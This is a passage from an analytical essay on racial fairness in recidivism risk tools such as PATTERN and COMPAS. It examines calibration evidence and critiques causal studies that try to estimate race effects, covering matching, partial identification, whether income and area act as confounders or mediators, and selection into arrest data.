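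The stakes are higher with PATTERN, the tool federal prisons use under the First Step Act of 2018. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programs, and those PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can earn 15. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the latest revalidation listed in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN scores 15 items, including age, criminal history and education, but not race.

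The consultants who carried out the review followed people for three years and counted any new arrest or return to federal custody, except for most traffic offenses. They then estimated how the rate differed by race among people with the same score. These are the results for men on the general recidivism tool, where "higher risk" means a rating of medium or high:

| Men | Base rate | PPV of "higher risk" | False positive rate | Difference from white men with the same score |
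|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 72% | 19% | – |
| Black | 50.0% | 66% | 41% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 66% | 23% | −4.3 points |
| Native American | 72.4% | 83% | 41% | +12.5 points |
| Asian | 27.7% | 67% | 12% | −9.3 points |

So PATTERN overpredicts the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men, and underpredicts that of Native American men. But on the separate tool for violent recidivism, Black men were 4.9 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score.

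The National Institute of Justice says these results show that PATTERN remains a "strong and valid predictor". In the sample as a whole, someone who reoffended had a higher score than someone who didn't in about 75% to 78% of comparisons. But the institute also says the tool predicts differently by race, which it calls "a form of racial bias" and its leading concern about PATTERN. It doesn't claim to know the cause, and says it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a group difference in the data is genuine or comes from systemic bias.

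I think this is the best evidence for the predictive view. The review found a fault in a tool that affects people's release dates, and it needed no assumption about hidden factors.

 Chouldechova's formula also helps to show how much of the gap in false positive rates the base rates can account for. If Black men had kept their base rate of 50% but had the same PPV and FNR as white men, their false positive rate would have been about 24%, not 41%. (This is only arithmetic. A group with higher scores overall will tend to have a lower FNR as well.)

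For women, base rates can't explain any of the gap in false positive rates. Black women reoffended less often than white women (26.6% vs. 34.2%) but had a slightly higher false positive rate (13% vs. 11%). If the tool had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black women as for white women, Black women's false positive rate would have been about 8%. Black women were also 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score. Unequal base rates make some conflict between fairness measures unavoidable, but they don't justify this miscalibration.

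### Verdicts that depend on the definition

The predictive view leaves open which measure should count. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model on National Institute of Justice data and tested each against more than a dozen definitions of fairness. The text gives the number of records as 250,000, but the tables add up to 25,750. The models were right about 66% to 74% of the time. Here are five of the comparisons, put into the terms used so far:

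| Test | Result | Joshi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4.2 to 8.8 points higher for Black people in all four models | Unfair to Black people |
| Share of low-risk predictions that prove right | 1.2 to 5.0 points higher for white people in all four | Unfair to white people |
| Calibration by race | Three models fail, one passes | Three models biased |
| Change only the recorded race | Two models treat people better if recorded as Black; no significant difference in the other two | No bias against Black people |
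| Compare with the most similar person of the other race | Black people treated worse in all four | Unfair to Black people |

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Joshi counts even a 0.1-point gap between the races as statistically significant, which is hard to believe in a sample of about 11,000 white and 15,000 Black people. The gaps in false positive rates are large enough to remain significant under a stricter test.

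Joshi concludes that researchers should establish stricter definitions of fairness, so that different definitions stop leading to different conclusions. But better statistics won't remove the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. A person who would not have reoffended may care most about the false positive rate, while a judge may care more about whether a given score means the same thing for everyone. Joshi left out the definitions that rely on a causal graph, arguing that the current literature on recidivism doesn't support drawing one. The tests in the table don't need a causal graph. Changing the recorded race shows how a model uses race, but not what race causes outside the model.

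### Leaving race out

In the running example, adding race to the model made it calibrated by race, but developers rarely have that option in practice. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reviewed eight of the most common tools in American criminal justice and found that none uses race. Most lawyers think using race would probably violate the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, although there is no settled precedent.

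Virginia's sentencing commission found that race was highly predictive of recidivism when it built its own tool. It accepted some loss of accuracy and left race out because race was "standing in" for things that are hard or impossible to measure, such as economic deprivation, inadequate schools and limited job opportunities. Duchi and colleagues worry about much the same hidden factors. The U.S. Parole Commission went further with its Salient Factor Score and also dropped employment and education because they were "heavily correlated with race", which turned two recorded factors into hidden ones.

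Yang and Dobbie show what happens to the other inputs when race is missing. In a simplified version of their model, H is 1 for people with a criminal record, R is 1 for Black people, and the outcome depends on both:

Y = β₀ + β₂H + β₃R + ε.

Because race and criminal record are correlated, we can also write R = α₀ + αH + v. Substituting this into the first equation gives

Y = (β₀ + β₃α₀) + (β₂ + β₃α)H + (ε + β₃v).

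A model without race therefore gives a criminal record the weight β₂ + β₃α instead of β₂. Yang and Dobbie call the extra term a proxy effect. They illustrate it with 100 invented defendants, half of them Black and half white, and failure to appear in court as the outcome. Of the Black defendants, 80% have a record, compared with 30% of the white defendants. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Black people make up 73% of those with a record and 22% of those without, and the difference, α, is about 0.5. Leaving race out therefore raises the weight on a record by about half of 33 points, to 70.7.

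The higher weight is correct for prediction, although Yang and Dobbie regard it as contaminated. In this example, people with a record miss court 70.7 percentage points more often than people without one. But the model without race is miscalibrated by race. It gives everyone with a record a risk of about 82%, whereas the model with race gives 91% for Black defendants with a record and 58% for white defendants with a record.

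Here, leaving out race lowers the scores of Black defendants with a record. In PATTERN's general tool, it seems to raise the scores of Black men and women, since they reoffend less often than white people with the same score. So leaving out race doesn't reliably protect anyone. Its effect depends on the sign of β₃, which a developer can estimate only with data on race.

Yang and Dobbie propose to include race when training the model, then give everyone the same value for race when scoring. The model learns the weight of 54.1 for a criminal record during training. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission took a similar approach in an interim version of its tool, controlling for race and county in the analysis but leaving both off the risk scale. Using data from New York City, Yang and Dobbie found that their two proposed algorithms substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained,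 compared with commonly used algorithms.

These scores aren't calibrated by race either. In the invented example they average 37% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants, while the actual rates are 20% and 80%, so the gap between the groups is 33 points smaller in the scores than in the actual rates. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether we see those 33 points as information or as something that should never count against a person. To decide, we would want to know why race predicts the outcome, which calibration data can't show.

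The consultants who review PATTERN are working on another remedy. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) concede that PATTERN's scores "do not seem fair" and add a fairness requirement to the model's training. This improves calibration within groups but makes the predictions less accurate. They warn that a perfectly calibrated model would give everyone the baseline rearrest rate. They can't mean calibration by race in the sense used here, because a single score would be far too high for Asian men and far too low for Native American men. In the running example, adding race improved both calibration and average accuracy, so part of the lost accuracy may come from leaving race out.

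### Where a fairness check stops applying

In the running example, the model that uses crime type and race would pass a calibration test in the first county and fail it in the second, where fewer members of A live in high-unemployment areas. The first result is correct for the first county, but applying it to the second requires the stability form of the assumption, which is false here. A model that also used local unemployment would give scores of 60% and 30% and be calibrated in both counties.

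Someone who holds the predictive view can reply that officials should retest the model wherever they use it. That is sensible, but it takes years. The 2024 review of PATTERN followed people for three years after release, so it covers people who left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020. The results can also change from one year to the next. Overprediction for Black women grew from 6.9 points among those released in fiscal 2018 to 7.9 among those released in fiscal 2019, while overprediction for Hispanic men fell from about 6 points to 4.3. These changes are small and could partly be due to chance. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changes in arrest rates over time may have influenced the results, but adds that PATTERN already overpredicted for Black women in the data used to develop it.

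The institute expected results for the next group, released between October 2019 and September 2020, to be harder to interpret. The pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed whom the police arrested, and some of these people may have left prison earlier because of their PATTERN scores. Regular testing also depends on someone requiring it. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit for Congress, the Justice Department's duty to report annually on the First Step Act expired in 2025. The 2022 version of PATTERN was still the most recent.

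A change in release policy can undo calibration even if the county stays the same. While judges detain half of A's members from high-unemployment areas, a score of 46% is calibrated. If the judges start releasing everyone, the rate rises to 51% and the score is too low. The tool itself can cause such a change if its scores lead judges to release different people.

The test's value also depends on how accurately the label records reoffending. PATTERN's reviewers compared its scores with arrests and returns to custody, and the National Institute of Justice acknowledges concerns about counting arrests instead of convictions. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction. Until such a measure exists, the calibration tests apply only to rearrest.

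## The view that adjusting for recorded characteristics is enough

Calibration tests can show that race predicts a score, but not why. Some researchers think the public COMPAS data can also be used to find out why. They compare Black defendants with other defendants who have the same recorded characteristics, and treat any remaining gap in scores as an effect of race. This inference requires the causal-effect form of the assumption, with the score in place of the outcome.

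Anyone who wants to know whether a tool treats people differently because of their race has good reason to adjust for other differences between the groups, such as age. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested a very crude rule on the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Although the rule uses only age, its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Black defendants were younger when COMPAS scored them, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants.

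### Matching, weighting and causal forests

Suppose a tool has labelled some of 200 defendants high risk, and the file records only their race and age.

| Age | Black defendants | Labelled high risk | Other defendants | Labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60 | 55% | 30 | 40% |
| 30 and over | 40 | 25% | 70 | 20% |

Overall, 43% of the Black defendants and 26% of the others have the label, a gap of 17 points.

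Matching pairs each Black defendant with someone from the other group who has the same recorded characteristics. There are 60 young Black defendants but only 30 young people in the other group, so each of the 30 is matched twice. The matched comparison group is then 60% young, like the Black defendants, and 32% of it has the label, which reduces the gap to 11 points.

Weighting keeps everyone but counts some people more than others. Each person's weight is one divided by their group's share of their age band. Two thirds of the under-30s are Black, so a young Black defendant counts as 1.5 people and a young defendant from the other group as 3. After weighting, 45% of each group is under 30, and the gap is 38.5% minus 29%, or 9.5 points. Matching gives a different answer because it estimates the gap for people like the Black defendants, who are mostly young, while weighting estimates it for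 everyone.

Few people match exactly on a dozen characteristics, so researchers often estimate each person's propensity score, here the probability that someone with those characteristics is Black, and match people whose scores are close. They may also set a caliper, the maximum distance allowed between matches.

A causal forest grows many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits part of the data by recorded characteristics to find groups with different racial gaps. It compares Black and other defendants within these groups and combines the results.

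All three methods make the two groups alike on the characteristics in the file, but not on anything the file leaves out. If nothing outside the file is related to both race and the score, then race is distributed as though by chance among people of the same age, and the remaining gap in scores is the effect of race.

### Two studies that find an effect of race

In *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, Khademi and Honavar applied four kinds of matching to 3,373 cases from ProPublica's file on violent reoffending. They looked for white defendants similar to each of 1,893 Black defendants, then ran a regression on the matched data. Their measure is an odds ratio. If 30% of white defendants were predicted to be high-risk, an odds ratio of 1.87 would mean that about 44% of comparable Black defendants were too. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

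| Matching method | White defendants used | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 780 | 2.08 | 1.26 to 3.45 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbor with caliper | 910 | 1.29 | 0.83 to 1.99 | 0.257 |
| Mahalanobis distance with caliper | 852 | 1.39 | 0.79 to 2.47 | 0.253 |
| Full matching | 1,447 | 1.87 | 1.21 to 2.89 | 0.005 |

Mahalanobis distance compares the characteristics themselves, allowing for their spread and correlation. Full matching sorts people into small sets, each with at least one person of each race. Khademi and Honavar trust full matching most because it used the most people and left the two groups almost identical in their propensity scores.

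Khademi and Honavar describe their results as strong evidence of racial bias, which seems overstated when two of the four estimates are not statistically significant. The four intervals overlap a good deal, so the estimates don't contradict one another. Khademi and Honavar suggest that the two weak results arose because the calipers excluded important cases, but this explanation doesn't fit their table very well. Every method kept all 1,893 Black defendants, and both methods with calipers used more white defendants than the nearest-neighbor method that found the largest effect.

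Khademi and Honavar state the condition for their reading. Their estimates are doubly robust "in the absence of unmeasured confounding", meaning that the estimates are right if either the matching or the regression is right. This protects against a badly chosen model but not against a missing variable, which would be missing from both steps. Khademi and Honavar also report, based on a separate calculation, that their estimates would survive fairly strong unmeasured confounding.

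Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make a bolder claim with more data in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They compare Black people with everyone else in 60,789 COMPAS score records, using weighting, three of the same kinds of matching and a causal forest. The estimates are 0.19 for weighting, 0.12 to 0.18 for matching and 0.12 for the causal forest, all with small standard errors. They conclude that race "actually causes higher risk scores", and that the average Black person gets a score 12% to 19% higher than other people with the same criminal history, socioeconomic status and location.

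The list of variables in their appendix doesn't support this description.

| What the article says it controls for | The closest variables in its appendix |
|---|---|
| Criminal history | Legal status (such as pretrial or probation violator) and custody status |
| Socioeconomic status | Marital status |
| Location | The agency that handled the case |

The other variables include sex, year of birth, language and the type of assessment. None of them records income, education or location, the hidden factors that Duchi and colleagues named. "Broward County" appears, but as the name of an agency that accounts for 0.2% of the records, not as a home address. The variables also omit employment and prior arrests, although most other studies of COMPAS include criminal history.

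The adjustment probably should not include the recommended supervision level, which the appendix lists on a scale from 1 to 4. In New York, this recommendation comes from COMPAS itself, according to a validity study by the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services. If that is also true in Florida, controlling for the level means comparing people whom the tool has already put in the same category. This would tend to hide a racial gap, so the true gap between people whose records are otherwise alike may well be larger than the estimates. If the recommendation does come from COMPAS, that would also explain how a simple regression on these data could classify 86% of the records correctly without any criminal history.

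The size of the effect is also unclear. The results table gives no unit, and the text presents 0.19 as 19%. If the outcome is the score from 1 to 10, as the data description suggests, 0.19 is about a fifth of a point, or about 5% of the mean score of 3.6. The number of records also overstates the amount of information. A third of the records are scores for general recidivism, a third for violence and a third for failure to appear in court, so each assessment apparently occurs three times.

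Cofone and Khern-am-nuai regard the agreement between their methods as evidence that the effect is causal. But the methods all use the same variables, so none of them could detect the influence of a variable that the file lacks. The estimates also vary more than the text implies. For Hispanic people, the article reports a range of 5% to 9%, but its table includes a fifth estimate, from nearest-neighbor matching, of about 20%.

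### What COMPAS asks and the public data leaves out

If the tool labeled the 200 defendants high risk only when they had no job, the percentages in the table would be the shares of people without a job. The tool would use neither race nor age, and an auditor who could match defendants on employment would find no racial gap. An auditor who could match only on age would still find an 11-point gap and call it an effect of race.

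The real tool is more complicated, but the auditors have the same problem. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions behind each COMPAS scale. Several scales cover the very factors that are missing from the public data:

| Scale | Questions | Examples | Part of the recidivism scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational/Education | 12 | High school diploma, usual grades, current job, difficulty of finding work above minimum wage | Yes, both general and violent |
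| Financial | 5 | Barely enough money to get by, trouble paying bills | Not listed |
| Social Environment | 6 | Crime, gangs and drugs in the neighborhood | Not listed |
| Residential Instability | 10 | Moves in the past year, time at current address | Not listed, but all ten feed the failure-to-appear score |

So the company asks about money, schooling and neighborhood, but only schooling and work enter its recidivism scores directly. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company makes a similar point about the questionnaire as a whole. It objects to critics who wrote that COMPAS has 137 inputs, because most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. (Agencies can choose which scales to use, so the manual may not describe Broward County's version exactly.)

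Rudin and colleagues report that, according to the company's documentation, the violent score is a weighted sum of five inputs. The score falls with current age and age at first arrest, and rises with scales measuring past violence, failures on probation or parole, and problems with schooling or work.

None of the questions behind these scales is about race. A computer program calculates the raw score, so two people of the same age who give the same answers should get the same score, whatever their race. An auditor who had every input and used it correctly would therefore find no racial gap. Since the formula doesn't respond to race itself, the gap that remains in the studies above comes from inputs the auditors didn't have, unless they modelled the recorded characteristics badly or the records contain errors.

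COMPAS could still be biased. If discrimination leaves Black defendants with worse schooling and fewer jobs, then a gap caused by their answers about schooling and work is still an effect of race. But matching defendants on the public file can't establish that the gap arose this way.

Another of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's results suggests that the missing inputs matter a great deal. They ran the same analysis on marital status and found that married people get scores 31% to 33% lower than unmarried people "who are otherwise similar", a larger effect than they found for race. Yet neither recidivism score uses a question about marriage, and the failure-to-appear score uses only a question about living with family, which can include a spouse. The gap more likely arises because married defendants more often have jobs, diplomas or short criminal records, none of which are in the file. Marriage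 may have helped some of them find work or stay out of trouble, but the estimate can't separate that from differences that existed before they married.

Rudin and colleagues tried to fill the gaps in the public data by adding records from the county clerk's office. They could then calculate all four items on criminal involvement, eight of the nine on violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the 12 on schooling and work or the 10 on substance abuse. They also warn that the public record may not match what the tool was given. One man with 40 prior charges, including attempted armed robbery, got the lowest possible score for violence. They think such scores should be impossible unless someone entered his history incorrectly or left it out. In such cases, an auditor who matches on prior charges is matching on information the tool was not given.

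They therefore reject earlier attempts to explain COMPAS scores from ProPublica's variables alone. If age or race is correlated with the missing answers, for example, a model will attribute the answers' influence to that variable.

Rudin and colleagues look for people whose missing answers should add nothing to their scores. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. At any age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone arrested for the first time who has the least risky answer to everything else. The lower edge of the points on a plot of scores against age then shows what age alone contributes. That edge is curved, although the documentation describes a straight line. The general score falls by 0.056 raw points per year up to age 33, then by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

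This is a clever way to work around the missing data if such people exist at most ages, which the researchers could check only for the scales they had. They then subtracted the age curve from everybody's score and tested whether race helped to predict the remainder. It helped only a little, reducing the typical error of a linear model from 0.572 to 0.562 raw points and that of their best model from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that, among people with the same age and criminal record, the scores show "at most weak dependence on race", and that ProPublica was probably wrong.

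But a small gain in accuracy doesn't imply a small racial gap. If race is coded as two groups, the fall in the linear model's mean squared error is roughly the square of the gap times the variance of race that the other variables leave unexplained. That variance can't be more than 0.25, so

gap ≥ √((0.572² − 0.562²) / 0.25) ≈ 0.21 raw points.

For a defendant under 33, this is equivalent to being nearly four years younger, according to the researchers' age curve. The gain in accuracy is small because COMPAS scores vary so much for other reasons.

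Their criticism of ProPublica is also less damaging than it looks, because the regression they say assumed a linear effect of age actually sorted people into three age bands. The middle band runs from 25 to 45, though, so it could still hide age differences between Black and white defendants.

The last step of their analysis has the same weakness as the audits they criticize. Subtracting the age curve does not remove the influence of answers about schooling, work or drug use, so any gap that remains may come from those answers. The result is at most evidence of the gap's size in the public file, not of its cause.

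### A study that allows for hidden common causes

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) drop the assumption that the recorded characteristics include every common cause. They want to find the range of causal effects that fits the data when some common causes may be unrecorded.

They begin by reducing each variable in the COMPAS data to two values: Black or not, over 30 or not, male or female, felony or misdemeanor, more than two prior charges or not, and a score above 5 or not. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference then tests which variables are independent of one another once others are held fixed, and uses the results to find which causal graphs could have produced the data. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a two-headed arrow where two variables share a hidden cause. Several graphs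 usually fit, so the researchers use background knowledge, such as the fact that a person's charges can't affect their race, to narrow them down to one.

The next step searches for hidden factors that could have produced the data, without needing to know what they are. Race, charge, prior charges and score have 16 possible combinations of values, and the researchers prove that a hidden factor with 17 states is enough to represent any hidden factor, however complicated, when calculating a given effect. They used 20 states. A computer repeatedly draws a distribution for the hidden factors, along with rules that turn them into the recorded data, and calculates the effects of race that would follow. The researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000, and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval.

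They divide the racial gap into three parts. The direct effect is what changing a person's race would do to the score with everything else fixed. The indirect effect runs through mediators such as prior charges. The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two groups if nobody's score reflected any effect of being Black. With Z = 1 for Black defendants and Z = 0 for others, and S(0) for the score that a person would have had if not Black, it is

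P(S(0) > 5 | Z = 1) − P(S(0) > 5 | Z = 0).

The 95% interval for the spurious effect is 23 to 28 percentage points. The direct and indirect effects are exactly zero.

These zeros have no uncertainty, unlike a measured effect, because they come from the graph. In the graph that Rho and colleagues chose, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score, so the second step would have produced zeros from any data. If race has no effect on anyone's score, S(0) is the score that the person got, and the formula above gives the raw gap as the spurious effect. In these data, about 49% of Black defendants and 23.5% of others score above 5, a gap of 25.4 percentage points. The interval is this gap with a margin of error around it.

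A direct effect of zero is more believable than an indirect effect of zero. The first is consistent with Northpointe's list of questions, which doesn't include race. The second is a much stronger claim, because it means that being Black doesn't affect a person's prior charges or anything else that raises the score. Rho and colleagues don't seem to believe this in general. When they introduce their method, they draw an arrow from race to prior criminal record and explain that a judge may treat the same act more strictly because of racial bias, but the graph they use for COMPAS doesn't have that arrow.

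They acknowledge that another algorithm could give a slightly different graph, and that their findings depend on the graph being right. The coarse coding makes errors more likely. Someone with three prior charges and someone with 30 look identical in these data, so most of the information about criminal history has become a hidden factor. Age offers a partial check, because the documentation says that being older lowers the score, other things being equal. One of their estimates of the direct effect of being over 30 ranges from −24 points to about zero, but another, averaged over a different group of people, ranges from about zero to +10. In simulated data with a known answer, the method did produce intervals that contained the true value.

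The paper also describes the spurious effect in a misleading way. It states that a person who isn't Black would have had a 23 to 28 point higher probability of a high score if they had been Black, through spurious paths alone. But on this graph, changing the person's race would change nothing, which is consistent with the paper's own finding that COMPAS satisfies a standard definition of counterfactual fairness with respect to race. The 23 to 28 points are a difference between two groups of people, not a change that would happen to any one person.

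An analyst could just as easily draw the opposite conclusion from the same 25 points, as with the 15-point gap in the running example. If race and the score have no hidden common cause, and race causes the groups' differences in criminal record, charge and schooling, then all 25 points are an effect of race.

The published studies differ in much the same way, although all of them use data from Broward County:

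| Study | What it assumes | What it concludes about race |
|---|---|---|
| Khademi and Honavar | Matching leaves no hidden common cause | Race raises the odds of a high-risk prediction, by 1.87 times in the preferred estimate |
| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai | The same, with no criminal history in the listed variables | Race causes higher scores |
| Rudin and colleagues | The lowest scores at each age show the contribution of age | At most weak dependence on race |
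| Rho and colleagues | Hidden common causes exist, and no causal path leads from race to the score | No causal effect, but a spurious one of 23 to 28 points |

Rho and colleagues still think the spurious effect is unfair, and they give the example of a hidden zip code. If the outcome were actual reoffending, they might accept that a link through zip code is not unfair. A risk score is different, because an algorithm that can infer where people live may use this to discriminate against Black defendants. This position is reasonable, but it makes their verdict on fairness depend on which information a tool should be allowed to use, rather than on whether race causes the score. For the COMPAS recidivism scores, zip code would also have to act through other answers, since the manual lists no neighborhood questions among the scores' components.

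Northpointe could settle some of this by releasing defendants' answers to its 12 questions on schooling and work. An auditor could then calculate how much those answers account for the racial gap in scores among defendants of the same age and criminal record. An auditor who adjusted for every input should find no gap, which would confirm that the formula ignores race but not show whether race had affected the inputs. Rearrest is harder to audit than the score because it depends on the decisions of defendants and the police. Unlike the COMPAS formula, those decisions have no fixed list of inputs, so even the company can't know that it has recorded everything that matters.

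## Whether income, education and location are confounders or consequences of race

The public files lack each defendant's income, schooling and address, but adjusting for them could make an estimate of the effect of race worse. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) gives the standard advice, which is to adjust for confounders but generally not for mediators. Duchi and colleagues call income, location and education "unobserved confounders", but a confounder in the strict sense is a common cause of race and rearrest, and a man's income at 30 doesn't cause his race.

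The loose wording is harmless for prediction because the stability form of the assumption doesn't involve causes. But under the causal-effect form, the meaning of an adjusted racial gap depends on whether income, education and location are causes or consequences of race.

### Income and area as consequences of race

On the simplest reading, race affects income, education and neighborhood, which in turn affect rearrest. For example, an employer may turn down Black applicants, and those who stay out of work are more likely to be arrested. Race may also affect rearrest directly, for instance if officers stop Black people more often than white people on the same street. Income is a mediator on this reading, so adjusting for it removes only the part of race's effect that runs through income.

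In the running example, adjusting for area reduces the racial gap from 15 points to zero. Whether this means that race has no effect depends on why so many more members of A live in high-unemployment areas. If landlords elsewhere turned them away because of their race, all 15 points are an effect of race, which acts through where people can live.

The two readers can agree on every number. Zero is the direct effect of race, meaning its effect among people who live in the same kind of area, but it is the total effect only if something other than race led the groups to live in different places. Research on policing has the same ambiguity. Phenomenal World (2020) describes experts who accept that racial disparities in policing are "because of race" in a broad sense, as they would not exist without a racial hierarchy. Such researchers usually try to answer a narrower causal question.

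### Birthplace and family circumstances

Circumstances already in place when a person was born, such as family wealth and birthplace, are better candidates for confounders. On this reading, historical events such as slavery, segregation and immigration affected the racial makeup of each neighborhood and the wealth of the families there. Family wealth and birthplace then affect where a child later lives and works, and so the risk of rearrest. Race and birthplace are associated through this shared history and neither causes the other, so adjusting for birthplace removes bias.

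Health researchers have the same problem with socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* suggests that whether it is a confounder or a mediator may depend on when in life it is measured. The paper treats position at birth as a possible confounder and position in adulthood as more likely a mediator.

To see how much this matters, suppose that we also knew where the defendants in the running example were born:

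| Born in | Group | Share of group | Now in a high-unemployment area | Risk of rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor neighborhood | A | 60% | 90% | 57% |
| Poor neighborhood | B | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Elsewhere | A | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| Elsewhere | B | 80% | 10% | 33% |

The averages are still 51% for A and 36% for B, but the gap among people with the same kind of birthplace is 9 points. An analyst who regards birthplace as a confounder will report an effect of 9 points and call the other 6 bias. An analyst who adjusts for current area will report zero, because that adjustment removes the effect along with the bias. An analyst who considers being born into a poor neighborhood part of what it means to belong to A will report the full 15 points.

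The choice between 9 and 15 depends on what we mean by race, so more records would not settle it. Treating the parents' race as a cause of the child's would not settle it either, because the parents' race is associated with the grandparents' wealth and neighborhood in the same way.

Studies rarely have data on birthplace, so they tend to adjust for a rough measure of adult income. This removes some of the effect of race, which can make the estimate too low, and leaves in some of the bias from family background, which can make it too high. Nobody can tell from the estimate alone which error is larger.

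### Whether race can be a cause at all

Some statisticians object to treating race as a cause at all. In 1986, Paul Holland argued that a cause must be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, change for a given person, such as whether they take a drug. He excluded race because it is an attribute, and a person with a different one would "no longer be the same unit". On this view, the 15 points are only an association.

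Holland's slogan was "no causation without manipulation", but *Causal Agnosticism about Race* points out that he didn't specify what he meant by "manipulation". The economist James Heckman objected that Holland had confused defining an effect with estimating it. On his view, we may be able to define the effect of race even if no data would let us estimate its size.

*Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) still proposes using race in causal research, to study how it interacts with causes that we can change. In the running example, this would mean testing whether an improvement in the local job market reduces rearrest by more in one group than in the other. If the areas' risks reflect the job market itself, the reduction is the same in both groups, because the difference in risk between the areas is 30 points in each.

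The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson accept that there is no reasonable way to imagine intervening on race. They instead ask how much racial inequality would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighborhood circumstances as white people. In *Rejoinder* (2014), they explain that they wanted to interpret such analyses causally without imagining a change to race itself, and to show that the interpretation depends on whether researchers adjust for circumstances early or late in life.

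Their question has a clear answer in the running example. If 20% of A lived in high-unemployment areas, as 20% of B do, A's risk would be 36%, the same as B's. Equalizing where people live would therefore remove the whole 15-point gap, whether or not we call that gap an effect of race. This is useful to a government deciding what to change. But it holds only if living in a high-unemployment area causes rearrest, which it wouldn't if people already at high risk simply moved to places with low rents.

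James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose another solution, which is to study the person who makes the decision. An experimenter can't change a defendant's race, but can change what race an official believes the defendant to be, for example by changing the name on a file. The analyst may then adjust for anything that happened before the official learned the defendant's race, because it counts as background. This requires what Greiner and Rubin describe as a "willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Their approach could test whether an officer treats two people of different races on the same street differently, but it couldn't explain why the two racial groups live on different streets. It also suits a single decision better than rearrest over two years, which may involve many officers and encounters.

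American law often applies a similarly narrow test. The Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to prove that they would not have lost a legally protected right but for race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that, on the usual counterfactual account of causation, this means the person would have been treated better if their race, and nothing else, had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write that most researchers in causal inference define the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race, and commonly equate it with the legal concept of disparate treatment. They warn that studies of this effect could then be used in court to establish or discredit claims of discrimination.

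In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this definition. She grants that we can work around the practical difficulty of changing somebody's race, but argues that "the same person, but white" makes sense only if race is a superficial trait, like freckles. If race is a social category that has shaped a person's schooling, work and neighborhood since birth, no otherwise identical person exists to compare them with. She compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay while holding history, language and institutions fixed.

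She doesn't think switching to perceived race solves the problem, because officials interpret the rest of a file in light of the person's race. She argues that discrimination is partly a moral concept, so detecting it requires a theory of what is fair as well as an account of what the racial categories mean.

This is a strong objection to reading the zero in the running example as proof that nobody suffered discrimination. It is a weaker objection to VanderWeele and Robinson's approach, which doesn't need an otherwise identical person of another race. She also objects to their approach, asking why race would still be related to health in the same way after such a radical change in circumstances. The same doubt applies to rearrest. If half of A moved to other areas, employers and police there might not treat them as they treat the current residents, and the 36% would be wrong. But this doubt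 is about a forecast, so a housing experiment could partly resolve it.

### Selection into the arrest data

Race and rearrest could be associated in arrest data even if race had no effect on rearrest and the two had no common cause, because the data include only people who have been arrested. If race and conduct both affect the first arrest, looking only at people with an arrest creates an association between race and conduct. Because conduct also affects rearrest, race is then associated with rearrest too.

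In another invented county, each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are frequent offenders and 800 are occasional offenders. The police arrest 160 of the frequent offenders in each group, along with 320 of A's occasional offenders but only 80 of B's. Frequent offenders make up a third of the people arrested from A and two thirds of those from B. If 60% of frequent offenders and 30% of occasional offenders are rearrested, whatever their race, the rearrest rates will be 40% for A and 50% for B. Race has no effect on rearrest here. The gap exists because the police were initially four times as likely to arrest A's occasional offenders as B's, but an analyst might conclude that belonging to A *lowers* the risk by 10 points.

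Adjusting for income would help only if income helped identify who offends often. It could also introduce bias. Suppose that discrimination against group A and a hidden drug problem both reduce people's earnings. Poor defendants in group B will then be more likely than those in A to have the drug problem, since discrimination didn't reduce their earnings. If drug use leads to rearrest, comparing people with the same income will make A look safer relative to B than it should.

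Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show how far this problem reaches. Many methods for causal fairness, including those that ask what a prediction would have been if a person had belonged to another group, rely on an assumption called ignorability. With A for the group and X(a) for the characteristics a person would have had in group a, it is

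X(a) ⊥ A.

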